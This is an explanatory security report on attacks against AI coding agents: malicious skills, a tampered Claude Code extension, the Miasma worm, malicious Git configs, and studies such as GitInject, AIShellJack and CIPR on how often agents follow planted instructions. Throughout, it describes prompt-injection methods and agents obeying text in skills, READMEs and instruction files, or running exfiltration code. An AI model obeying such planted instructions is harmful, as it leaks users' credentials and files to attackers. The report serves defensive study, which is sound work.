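A skill consists of instructions, so a malicious skill can direct an agent without the extra step that a malicious package needs. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and Codex and Gemini CLI also support them. Three months later, two community websites listed more than 98,000 skills between them. The sites collected these mostly from public GitHub repositories and had no central vetting process.

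In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from the two sites and confirmed that 157, or about 0.16 percent, were malicious. They first searched every skill for patterns known from earlier attacks, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container that held fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers independently reviewed those 762, and the team counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. Most of the skills they rejected in this review were legitimate, such as credential managers and security testing tools. The sites have since removed or delisted all 157.

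This method produces few false alarms, but it misses some malicious skills. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers later rechecked a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9 percent were attacks that needed several sessions. If that sample is representative, they missed about 80 such skills. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired in time. An unfired trigger doesn't prove bad intent, so it's unclear how many of these skills are malicious. If all of them were, the share of malicious skills would be about 4 percent.

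A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills confirmed as malicious, or 54.1 percent. Each impersonated a different brand, but all 85 shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the skill never transmits the user's credentials. Without this actor's skills, the share of skills confirmed as malicious would be about 0.07 percent.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger concentration, with two accounts publishing 81 percent of the 703 malicious skills collected from public registries and sharing sites. Most belonged to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. One attacker uploading a new batch can therefore double the number of malicious skills, so that number is a poor measure of how many people are writing them.

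### Why other counts are higher

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*), who work for the security company Snyk, found at least one critical security issue in 534 of the 3,984 skills they scanned. That is 13.4 percent, more than 80 times the previous figure.

But a "critical issue" here is an alert from an automated detector. The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 of the skills (1.9 percent) were malicious. They didn't have time to review everything the detectors flagged, so the true number is probably higher.

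The detectors found suspicious downloads in 10.9 percent of the skills, malicious code in 5.3 percent and prompt injection in 2.6 percent, and some skills had more than one of these. Suspicious downloads are a broad category that can include a download from an unfamiliar GitHub user. Malware is often distributed that way, but so are many harmless hobby projects.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their detectors raised no critical alerts for the 100 most-used skills on another site, skills.sh. This is a fairly easy test because popular skills tend to be well made and come from known sources. False alarms are more likely with an obscure but harmless skill whose author hosts the files on a personal page. The researchers also recommend a scanner that Snyk develops.

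The two teams also studied different populations. Snyk's figure covers every skill that ClawHub, a marketplace popular with users of the personal agent OpenClaw, had hosted up to 3 February 2026. It therefore includes malicious skills that the marketplace had already removed, which a snapshot of current listings would leave out. Attackers were also targeting OpenClaw users at the time, and one party had created more than 40 malicious skills from the same pattern.

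Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, report a figure in between: language models classified 5.4 percent of 6,309 skills as malicious or suspicious. The skills came from ClawHub and from skillsmp, one of the two sites in the study of 98,380 skills. The researchers left out the most popular skills and those hardly anyone used. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat were tools for attacking computers, which security testers also use. When the researchers repeated 89 of the scans, the verdict stayed the same in 84 percent, so this figure is less stable than a count of confirmed cases.

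| Study | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 listed on two sites in January 2026 | Malicious behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same 98,380 | Matches with patterns from earlier attacks | 4.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 hosted on ClawHub up to February 2026 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
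| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | At least one critical alert from a detector | 13.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 of middling popularity in July and August 2026 | Verdict of malicious or suspicious from language models | 5.4% |

The gap shrinks when we compare similar measurements. Snyk's share of confirmed cases is about 12 times that of the larger study, and its share of automated alerts is about three times as high. Different detectors and populations could plausibly explain these differences, especially since one attacker can upload dozens of skills.

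Developers don't choose skills at random, so none of these figures is the chance that the next skill they install will be malicious. The clean result for the top 100 on skills.sh suggests that very popular skills are safer. Among less popular skills, popularity is a poor guide to safety. On skillsmp, Pandey and colleagues found no clear relation between how many stars a skill had and its chance of being a threat. On ClawHub, the most downloaded group had a lower rate than the least downloaded one, but Snyk's researchers warn that people can inflate download counts, and they saw many malicious skills with significant counts before the marketplace removed them.

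### Persuasion or ordinary malware?

It is hard to say how many malicious skills work by persuading the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified 632 harmful elements in their 157 skills and found 84.2 percent of them in the skills' main documents, which the agent reads as instructions. But only a third of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the agent through language. Many of the rest were steps, such as downloading and running a program, that were in the document instead of a separate script. Only 24 of the skills included an attempt to override the agent's other instructions.

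Snyk's researchers found prompt injection in 91 percent of their confirmed malicious skills, whereas Guo and colleagues write that it was nearly absent from theirs. Part of this disagreement seems to be about how to label the same kind of attack. About 86 percent of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected presented malware as software that had to be installed first. Guo and colleagues mostly count this as impersonating a dependency, yet they also use a skill of this kind to illustrate prompt injection. Both labels fit, because the agent treats a stranger's text as an ordinary setup step, as Claude Code did in the 0DIN demonstration, and then installs conventional malware.

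A few skills do harm without malware. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe an email skill that instructed the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The skill's normal job was to send email, so it needed no malicious program that a virus scanner could detect.

Reading a skill before installing it offers limited protection. Another skill in the study copied a legitimate presentation skill and added only three lines, which made it upload the user's files to an outside server. The two texts were 98.3 percent identical. A person comparing them would find the added lines at once, but someone who had only the copy might mistake them for a backup feature.

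### Harmless skills with too much authority

A skill can also create a risk that its author never intended. Pandey and colleagues rated each skill's exposure, meaning how serious the consequences could be given what the skill enables an agent to do. Among skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malice and 315 were classified as malicious or suspicious. To check the clean verdicts, they read every file in 140 skills drawn at random from all those the models had classified as benign, and found no hidden attacks.

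Installing a skill lets its author influence how the agent uses the permissions it already has, although it doesn't give the agent new ones. Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands (commands to the operating system), and 13 percent could use credentials.

A skill can expose an agent to malicious instructions even if its author is honest and it works as promised. Suppose a team installs a skill that collects customer comments from a public forum, compares them with the team's private sales data and posts a report to a website. A stranger can plant an instruction in a forum comment without changing the skill, and the agent will read that comment while it has access to the sales data and a way to publish it. By Pandey and colleagues' count, 628 of the 6,309 skills combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. They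 didn't observe any leaks.

Users can't easily see this authority before they install a skill. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any, and 59 percent of those lists left out something the skill could do. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its approval prompt and leaves unlisted tools available, which many users might not expect. Even an accurate list could therefore make a planted instruction more dangerous, because the agent could carry it out without asking.

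A skill can also change after someone has checked it. Of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency, 99 percent left at least one without a fixed version, so a later installation may fetch different code. Some skills fetch their instructions again each time they are used. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose skill regularly downloaded new instructions from the site. Whoever controlled the site could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users without publishing a new skill.

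The exposure ratings probably exaggerate how much risk a skill adds, because a coding agent can usually run commands before the user installs any skills. Half of the skills appeared able to run a shell command, and about one in twelve did so in its test session, although one session exercises only part of what a skill can do. Pandey and colleagues also keep their scoring instructions private, so the ratings are hard for others to check. Still, a marketplace that screens only for malicious intent would let all 1,306 of these skills through.

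### The altered Claude Code extension

Choosing an extension from a well-known company avoids many of these problems, but only if the marketplace delivers what the company published. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*.

This extension, which Arghire reported on, opened a hidden connection and also tried to give the attacker a way to log in remotely. The remote login usually failed because the code contained errors and because turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension didn't have on most machines. But the extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker and installed background programs that kept retrying the connection. Those programs could remain after the user removed the extension, so Cursor published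 clean-up scripts and advised affected users to replace their credentials.

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explained how the attacker got in. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a supplier that trained and ran models for it. The attacker obtained the key and copied stored records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those to reach some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials. One of these let the attacker place the altered extension directly in the cache of ready-to-download copies behind Cursor's marketplace.

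Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) attributes this account to Cursor itself. Cursor has an obvious interest in tracing the start of the attack to a supplier, but it also admits that it stored credentials in session records and shared those records with another company.

Anthropic's own distribution wasn't affected. Cursor states that Anthropic didn't publish the altered copy and that the attack didn't use a flaw in Anthropic's product. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that The Register quoted a member of Anthropic's technical staff as saying that the official channels were fine. Open VSX, the public registry that supplies extensions to Cursor's marketplace, never held the malware either. The attacker replaced the file at a later point in distribution,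 so a security review of the extension at Anthropic or Open VSX would have found nothing wrong.

Cursor says at most 5,000 people were affected, based on who requested the cached versions that day. The malicious code could have run on far fewer machines. The first notice named only version 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS. Cursor later added version 2.1.312, so someone who read only the first notice might have wrongly concluded that their machine was clean.

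### Pinned versions and Plugin4Shell

A tool can detect a swapped file by comparing its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents, with the fingerprint of the original. The original's fingerprint has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. In the Cursor incident, checking the file against a fingerprint from Anthropic would have exposed the altered copy, even though its name and version number looked right.

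A missing check of this kind caused Plugin4Shell, a flaw in plugin installation that became public in September 2026. Plugins are add-ons that can each give an agent several things, such as skills, hooks and tool servers. Careful teams pin a plugin, meaning they tell their tools to install one exact version, usually one they have reviewed. The affected tools did not check that the plugin they received was the pinned version.

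Because of that gap, a pin sets which version the tool requests but doesn't guarantee its contents. Suppose a team reviews a plugin, pins that version and sets up a new laptop a month later. If someone has replaced the version's contents in the meantime, the laptop installs the replacement. Checking the team's settings won't reveal the problem, because they still name the reviewed version.

Pinning is still useful without the check, because many attackers publish a new malicious version instead of replacing an old one. The attacker who took over the axios maintainer's account did this, so a project that stayed on an earlier version wouldn't have received the malware.

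## How can one compromised machine endanger others?

Developers routinely pass files to each other, and mostly accept them because they know the sender. An attacker who controls one machine or account can use that trust to reach others. The axios attacker, for example, needed only one maintainer's account to reach every project that installed the altered versions.

### How altered files travel

A developer's laptop probably holds a credential for sending changes to the team's repository, so malware that infects the laptop can send changes too. Colleagues receive these changes with their next update, in a folder they already trust. If the developer also maintains a public package, the malware may be able to publish a new version to users outside the team.

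Malicious files can also spread through synchronised folders and archives, without Git or a registry. A synchronisation service automatically copies an altered file to everyone who shares the folder. An archive sent to a client contains everything that was in the folder when the developer packed it, including any malicious files.

A build server is often a better target for an attacker than a laptop. It may hold a whole team's publishing credentials, and nobody is sitting at it to notice something odd. Its releases also carry the project's real name.

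### The Miasma campaign

The 2026 campaign that Unit 42 described, which altered 32 packages, is known as Miasma. The packages appeared on npm on 1 June under the name of Red Hat's cloud services. According to Microsoft (2026), the attackers hijacked the pipeline that normally builds and publishes them. Tenable notes that the monitoring company Whiteintel had detected a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub credential and session cookie. These could explain how the attackers got in, but finding them doesn't prove that the attackers used them.

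The packages came from Red Hat's own pipeline, so they carried valid provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built a package. Checking this record wouldn't have helped, because it was accurate. The same check might have caught the altered axios versions, which bypassed that project's normal publishing process.

Installing one of the packages ran Miasma, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm. Miasma spread by using the credentials it collected to publish altered versions of other packages the victim maintained and to add files to the victim's repositories. By 3 June it had reached 57 more packages from unrelated maintainers, according to Securonix (2026). One of them, from the company Vapi, had more than 408,000 downloads a month.

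The added files gave Miasma a second way to reach developers. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one change that added six files to mantine-datatable, a JavaScript library for displaying tables. One contained the malware, and the other five were settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and npm that could each start it. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories in the campaign.

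A developer could therefore run Miasma by opening an affected project and accepting the trust prompt, without installing any altered package. A scanner that checks only dependencies would miss the malware because it was among the project's own files.

Microsoft found that the malware skipped each repository's default branch (the version of a project that people normally see first) and any branch protected against direct changes. Someone who downloaded a project would have avoided these files by staying on the default branch, but might have encountered them after switching to another. This is mildly encouraging for teams that protect their branches, although the attackers may have skipped the default branch only to attract less attention.

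Tenable counts three waves in five days, after which GitHub had disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organisations. It says the Red Hat packages get 80,000 to 117,000 downloads a week. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and a weekly figure can include harmless versions, so these numbers don't show how many victims there were.

Apostol reports in *Over 30 Red Hat npm Packages Compromised by Shai-Hulud Malware Variant* that Red Hat has confirmed the breach was limited to its internal development tools and didn't affect customers. Red Hat's customers may well have been unaffected, but anyone could install the packages from npm.

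### Why removing the package was not enough

Like an altered AGENTS.md, the files that Miasma wrote to a repository or a developer's computer stay there after npm removes the package.

For example, a developer installs an altered package on Monday, and the malware adds its files to a branch of the team's project. On Tuesday npm removes the package, and the developer deletes it, thinking the problem is solved. On Wednesday a colleague switches to that branch, opens the project and approves it. The malware now has the colleague's credentials, which may give it access to other repositories and packages. It could also return to the first developer's machine by the same route.

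Hooks in the developer's own settings, such as those Tenable traced to the related Mini Shai-Hulud worm, would remain even if the developer deleted the whole project.

Stolen credentials also keep working until someone cancels them. GitHub cancelled the npm tokens that could publish without a second login step, but Microsoft still advised anyone exposed to replace their other credentials. The order of the clean-up matters because the malware planted a decoy credential and could delete the user's home folder if someone cancelled that credential.

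### Google's account of UNC6780

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group that it tracks as UNC6780. The group has compromised software on npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python) and Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made software environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the group's malware steals publishing credentials from build servers and places files in the project folders that AI coding assistants use. The group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, so whoever misuses a stolen credential may have had no part in the original attack.

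All of this closely resembles Miasma. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* treats UNC6780 as another name for TeamPCP and reports that the group developed both Shai-Hulud and Miasma.

That still doesn't show who carried out each attack, because the code for both worms is public. Google expects others to copy the group's methods. The same developers probably wrote the malware, but someone else could have run a particular wave.

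In one campaign, an attacker used an AI chatbot to plan and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, while Infosecurity Magazine attributes it only to "a financially-motivated threat actor".

The attribution matters less than it might seem to a developer deciding what to do, because anyone could still download the code even if one group were arrested.

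### Copying a folder and cloning a repository

Miasma's files travelled through Git like any other project files. On 1 September 2026, the company Manifold Security disclosed a problem with the files that hold a repository's local Git settings. These files are included when someone copies the whole folder, but not when someone clones the repository (downloads it through Git).

When coding agents start, they run Git in the background to check a project's state. In the agents that Manifold tested, this check could start a program named in the copied settings. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

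Manifold, quoted in Blake's *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (2026), says such a folder could arrive via "a shared .zip, a shared drive, a sync folder, a USB stick". These are ordinary ways to hand over work. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) notes that web agencies often inherit a client's old site as a folder because the client never had a repository address to give them.

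Manifold reported eight flaws in seven agents and said it had seen the same pattern in other agents it didn't name. Four of the eight flaws were still open when it published.

| Agent | State when Manifold published |
|---|---|
| Codex | Fixed (command-line version 0.131.0) |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Claude Code, first flaw | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second flaw | Open in 2.1.252 |
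| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 |

Blake lists Codex as still vulnerable, but on the day of the disclosure OpenAI published its own records of the flaw, which list the versions that fix it. OSV's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* (2026) had recorded a fix for Hermes Agent by 5 September. Manifold's results for Qwen Code and Grok Build are three months old, so newer versions may be safe.

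The status of the second Claude Code flaw is less certain. The security company grith checked three newer versions on 9 September and found that Claude Code now overrides the dangerous Git setting whenever it runs Git. grith infers in *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* that Anthropic fixed this flaw between versions 2.1.252 and 2.1.263.

Digital Matters, however, describes one Claude Code path as unresolved nine days after the disclosure. It also says that one of the eight flaws used a different setting, which Manifold withheld. If that was the second Claude Code flaw, grith may have checked the wrong setting. Updating to version 2.1.265 or later, as Digital Matters recommends, is sensible, but the path may still be open.

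The Hacker News reports that Anthropic fixed this flaw in November 2025 by changing Claude Code's start-up to stop this check from running before the user granted trust. Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026.

A team can avoid most of this by sending a repository's address instead of its folder. If only a folder is available, Manifold advises inspecting its Git settings before starting an agent there. A clone leaves out the sender's local Git settings, and in that respect Digital Matters is right to say "Cloning a Repo Is Safe" in its headline. But a clone includes the editor and agent settings that Miasma added, so SafeDep is also right to warn that opening a cloned repository is no longer safe.

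### Agents in build pipelines

Many projects now run a coding agent on the build server, where it automatically reviews pull requests or sorts bug reports. On a public project, almost anyone can write the text that this agent reads. The agent also holds a credential for the repository and sometimes other secrets. A stranger who misleads it may gain some of the access that would otherwise require breaking into a maintainer's machine.

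*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GitHub, but only in setups where the agent starts on a stranger's contribution without a maintainer's approval. A search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files (the instructions for a build server) that referred to Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code on GitHub. Another 2,200 referred to the equivalent for Codex and 1,600 to the one for Gemini CLI. The search doesn't show how many of these files use the setup that was tested.

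Researchers created temporary repositories, ran real workflows in them and checked what the agents had done. They tried eleven attacks across workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent, with five runs of each. At least one serious attack worked against every provider.

Six of the nine models resisted every attack aimed at leaking credentials or distorting a review when the planted text was in a pull request's description or a bug report. But seven of the nine failed both attacks when the text was in an instruction file that the pull request added. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both, and newer models have since replaced them.

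The workflow caused much of this difference. It downloaded the proposed version of the project, which had not yet been approved, and the harness loaded the stranger's instruction file from it as the project's own guidance before the review began. In one test, Claude missed a security weakness in the proposed code that it had reported when the instruction file was absent.

The researchers repeated two Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, and both also worked there in all five runs. Five runs is a small sample. An attack that never works in five attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 43 percent. For Gemini, the researchers had changed the workflow's trigger so that outside contributions could reach the repository's secrets. The theft of Gemini's own access key depended on that change.

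The team also compared its results with those from three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of 14 attacks that worked on the real build server, the best benchmark classed ten as harmless and the other two missed all 14. The simulated tools didn't reproduce details such as a credential that an earlier step had left on the server's disk. A good score in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is safe.

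Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against nine attacks that arrive by pull request and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent can only advise, not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Don't leave the repository credential on the server | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
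| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The previous three together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Accept only listed authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All of these except advice only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The obvious first step is to avoid leaving the credential on the server, because doing so had no downside in these tests. Preventing the agent from merging changes is also worthwhile, but its review can still be misleading, and a maintainer who relies on it may merge the change anyway.

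The author list looks perfect partly because all nine attacks came from strangers. It refuses automatic reviews to outsiders, which many open-source projects won't want. It also wouldn't stop an attacker using a listed colleague's account, which Miasma's operators could take over with stolen credentials.

On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, according to the title of Cline's post-mortem. Isbarov and colleagues cite that post-mortem for a chain of events that began with prompt injection and led to a poisoned cache and stolen credentials. A cache stores files that build jobs reuse to save time, so altering it in one job can affect a later job with more access. Anyone who installed the unauthorised version received it under Cline's real name, whether or not they used an agent in their own pipeline.

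### A simple calculation of spread

Whether malware like this keeps spreading depends on how many new machines each compromised machine infects. That number is roughly the number of people its files reach, times the share who install or open them, times the share of those whose machines the malware then takes over.

As an invented example, suppose malicious files from each compromised machine reach 200 people on average. If 5 percent of them (10 people) install or open the files, and the malware takes over 30 percent of those people's machines, it gains three machines. Those three infect nine more, and the fifth round adds 243. Growth stops only when each machine infects fewer than one other on average.

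| Change | People reached | Install or open | Taken over | New machines per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5% | 30% | 3 |
| Half as many install or open the files | 200 | 2.5% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Half as many takeovers | 200 | 5% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Both of these | 200 | 2.5% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Files reach a quarter as many people | 50 | 5% | 30% | 0.75 |

Waiting a few days before installing new versions lowers the share of developers who install a malicious one, since a registry may remove it in that time. Running unfamiliar projects in a sandbox without credentials lowers the share of takeovers that give the malware a way to spread. In this example, halving either share slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Halving both means each infected machine infects 0.75 others on average, so one infected machine leads to about three more in total before the spread dies out.

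Machines vary widely around the average of 200 people. Of 100 compromised machines, for example, two might each be able to publish to 10,000 people while the other 98 can't pass anything on. Removing the publishing credential from one of those two would halve the spread, whereas removing every credential from the other 98 would protect their owners without slowing it. A team that can't secure everything at once should therefore start with the machines and accounts that can publish, including any build server where an agent reads strangers' text.

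## How often do agents follow planted instructions?

In published tests, agents followed planted instructions anywhere from well under 1 percent to more than 90 percent of the time. When Forever reproduced the attack from the Downloads folder, Codex ran the malware in more than 90 percent of attempts. On a benchmark from September 2026, a single attack on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded about once in a thousand tries. The two tests used different models, files, tasks and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither percentage is much use to a developer who doesn't know how it was measured.

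### What the percentages measure

Researchers mostly report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. The alert rate is the share in which the agent warned the user about the planted content or refused to act on it.

The attack success rate and the alert rate don't have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose an agent sends out a secret file in 20 of 100 runs and raises an alert in 15. In five of those 15, the alert comes after the file has been sent. In the other 70 runs, the agent neither sends the file nor raises an alert. It may never have opened the planted file in those runs, so a slightly different task could have led to a leak.

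An attack's success rate applies only to the model, tool, permissions, task and number of attempts tested. The tool matters because it controls what the model reads and what happens to its output. Permissions matter because they can block a harmful action that the agent attempts. In one test, an open-source agent called OpenDevin found a private file and tried to send it to the researchers' server, but its sandbox blocked the connection. This attack counts as a success only if the researchers include attempted thefts.

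### Tests on older agents

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large test of coding agents. The test system, AIShellJack, has 314 planted instructions based on a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The researchers put each instruction in a file of coding rules, which developers often copy from the internet, and asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot to improve a project according to those rules. Both tools could run commands without asking for approval.

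When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9 and 84.1 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers also compared specific models on one of the five projects, where the choice of tool made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 76.8 percent of attacks succeeded in Cursor and 41.1 percent in Copilot. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the rates were 69.1 percent in Cursor and 52.2 percent in Copilot.

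These figures are for products from mid-2025. A run counted as a success even if the agent carried out only part of the planned action, although a manual check found that 89.6 percent of the successes were complete. Some of the actions were fairly harmless in themselves, such as looking around the system. Instructions to do that succeeded 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for instructions to send data out.

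A smaller experiment with 20 of the instructions is probably more useful today. When Liu and colleagues changed what the developer asked for, between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks still worked. The number ranged from 0 to 19 when they changed the wording around the planted instruction. The success rate therefore depends partly on how well the attacker writes, and a low rate may only mean that the researchers wrote unconvincing attacks.

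Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested whether agents follow instructions planted in project documentation. They took 500 real README files, spread evenly across five programming languages, and added text intended to make an agent send private data to a server. They counted an attack as successful only if the data reached the server. In the conditions where attacks worked best, 85 percent succeeded.

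The agent in that test ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is several generations old. The result is good evidence that a README can steer an agent, but a poor estimate of how often it would steer a current one.

The study's results on human reviewers are less dated than its results on agents. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people three altered README files each and asked them to suggest ways to make the text clearer or more complete. Nobody identified the planted instructions in any of the 45 reviews, although a few reviewers had a vague sense that something was wrong. The researchers deliberately didn't mention security, because developers rarely read a README looking for attacks. The participants came from one university, and a professional looking for planted text would presumably do better. Still, if a developer skims a README and notices nothing, that is weak evidence that the file is safe.

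Some models did much better when judging the file was their only task. When asked only whether a README was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90 percent of the files with planted text and none of the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged only 30 percent of the files with planted text. The samples look small, since every reported rate is a multiple of ten percent. In a separate simulation, GPT-4o and three other models had to work through the documentation, and they tried to follow the planted text between 46 and 79 percent of the time. A model that can recognise an attack may still miss it while working on another task.

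### The same malicious code in four tasks

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues studied this more closely in *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), using a benchmark called CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos"). They took 20 real open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and added code to each that would send a file from the computer to a server they controlled. They then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks: set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature.

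They also used four ways of wording the request, three sets of skills and rules, and two ways of placing the code. Testing every combination on every project took 1,920 runs. An automatic check recorded whether the server received the file, and they used another language model to classify, from the record of each run, whether Codex had raised an alert. Two people checked 192 of those records. Their final count of 20 alerts matched the model's, although their judgments differed from the model's on six runs.

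CIPR plants program code in a setup or test file, whereas the earlier tests planted text addressed to the model. The code doesn't have to persuade the model, because the attack succeeds if the agent runs the file during its work, as a developer might.

| Task | Attack success rate | Alert rate | Task completed | Completed without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
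| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

The attack succeeded about 5.3 times as often when Codex ran the tests as when it fixed a bug. (Zhu and colleagues call this a 4.5-fold difference, which doesn't match their own percentages.)

Codex raised an alert in only 1.3 percent of bug-fixing runs, so it wasn't more careful in them. The malicious code was in a test file, and an agent fixing one bug may run few or none of the tests. The code then stays in the project and may run when the next person or agent runs all the tests.

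Codex noticed the attack more often when setting up a project than when running tests. In the runs without extra skills or rules, it read the altered file in 86.4 percent of setup runs and 72.3 percent of test runs. When it had read the file, it raised an alert in 35.7 percent of setup runs but only 11.3 percent of test runs. Codex often ran the malicious code even after reading it, and the attack succeeded in 26.4 percent of these setup runs and 51.3 percent of these test runs.

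Zhu and colleagues think the task changes how the agent treats a file, so that it inspects the project's configuration during setup but simply uses the test files when it runs tests. In one project, Codex spotted a suspicious step in the setup file and warned the user before running it. When asked to run the tests in the same project, it ran an altered test file and then kept trying to get the tests to pass, without mentioning the malicious code.

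This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The malicious code was in a configuration file for the setup task and in a test file for the other three. Models may have learned more about malicious installation steps, a well-known danger, than about malicious tests. Comparing setup with another task, using the same code in the same file, would help settle this. The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs is cleaner because both used test files.

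The task mattered much less in AIShellJack, probably because the planted instructions were in rules files. The agent gets the text of a rules file whatever the task, but code in a test file does nothing until somebody runs it.

The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, indirect requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8 to 20.5 percent, but they also lowered the share of completed tasks from 62.3 to 54.7 percent. Both drops seem to have happened because the agents did less work. In one firmware project, Codex used its tools 52 times after a normal request and 37 times after a terse one, and the shorter run ended before it reached the malicious test. Writing vaguer requests doesn't help developers if the agent is safer only because it does less. Requests full of typing errors had an attack success rate of 26.5 percent, about the same as normal requests.

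### Why security rules produced warnings but little protection

Many developers add a line or two about security to their instruction files. CIPR tested this by adding rules such as a ban on running unverified code and a requirement to ask before contacting a server.

| What Codex was given | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| No skills or rules | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary skills | 25.5% | 10.1% |
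| Ordinary skills and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

The security rules raised the alert rate by almost half. The attack success rate fell by about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came during or after the attack. A late warning still lets the developer replace any stolen credentials, but it can't bring back a file that has already left the computer.

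A rule against running unverified code is also hard to apply when the user has just asked the agent to run some. The detailed results partly fit this. When the security rules were added to ordinary skills, the success rate fell from about 26 to 19 percent in setup and from about 49 to 43 percent when running tests, but rose from about 10 to 12 percent for bug fixes. Each figure comes from roughly 160 runs, so the differences may be due to chance, but rules seem more likely to help where the agent already inspects a file before using it.

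### How far the CIPR results extend

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without skills or rules on three other combinations of tool and model. The attack success rates were:

| Tool and model | Run the tests | Set up | Add a feature | Fix a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 29.6% | 11.9% | 4.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 23.8% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
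| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

Running the tests was the riskiest task in all four tools, though only by a small margin in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The overall attack success rate varied far more. Across all tasks, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.6 percent of the time in Codex and 7.7 percent in OpenCode, so the tool again made a large difference with the same model.

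The low rates at which OpenCode and Claude Code ran malicious code aren't good evidence of better judgement, because the two tools may have done less work. An agent that finished less of its work would also run less malicious code. An appendix lists completion rates of 20.6 percent for OpenCode and 36.8 percent for Codex, while Claude Code completed none of its 610 tasks. This scoring may be wrong, however, since another part of the paper gives Codex a rate of 64.3 percent under the same conditions.

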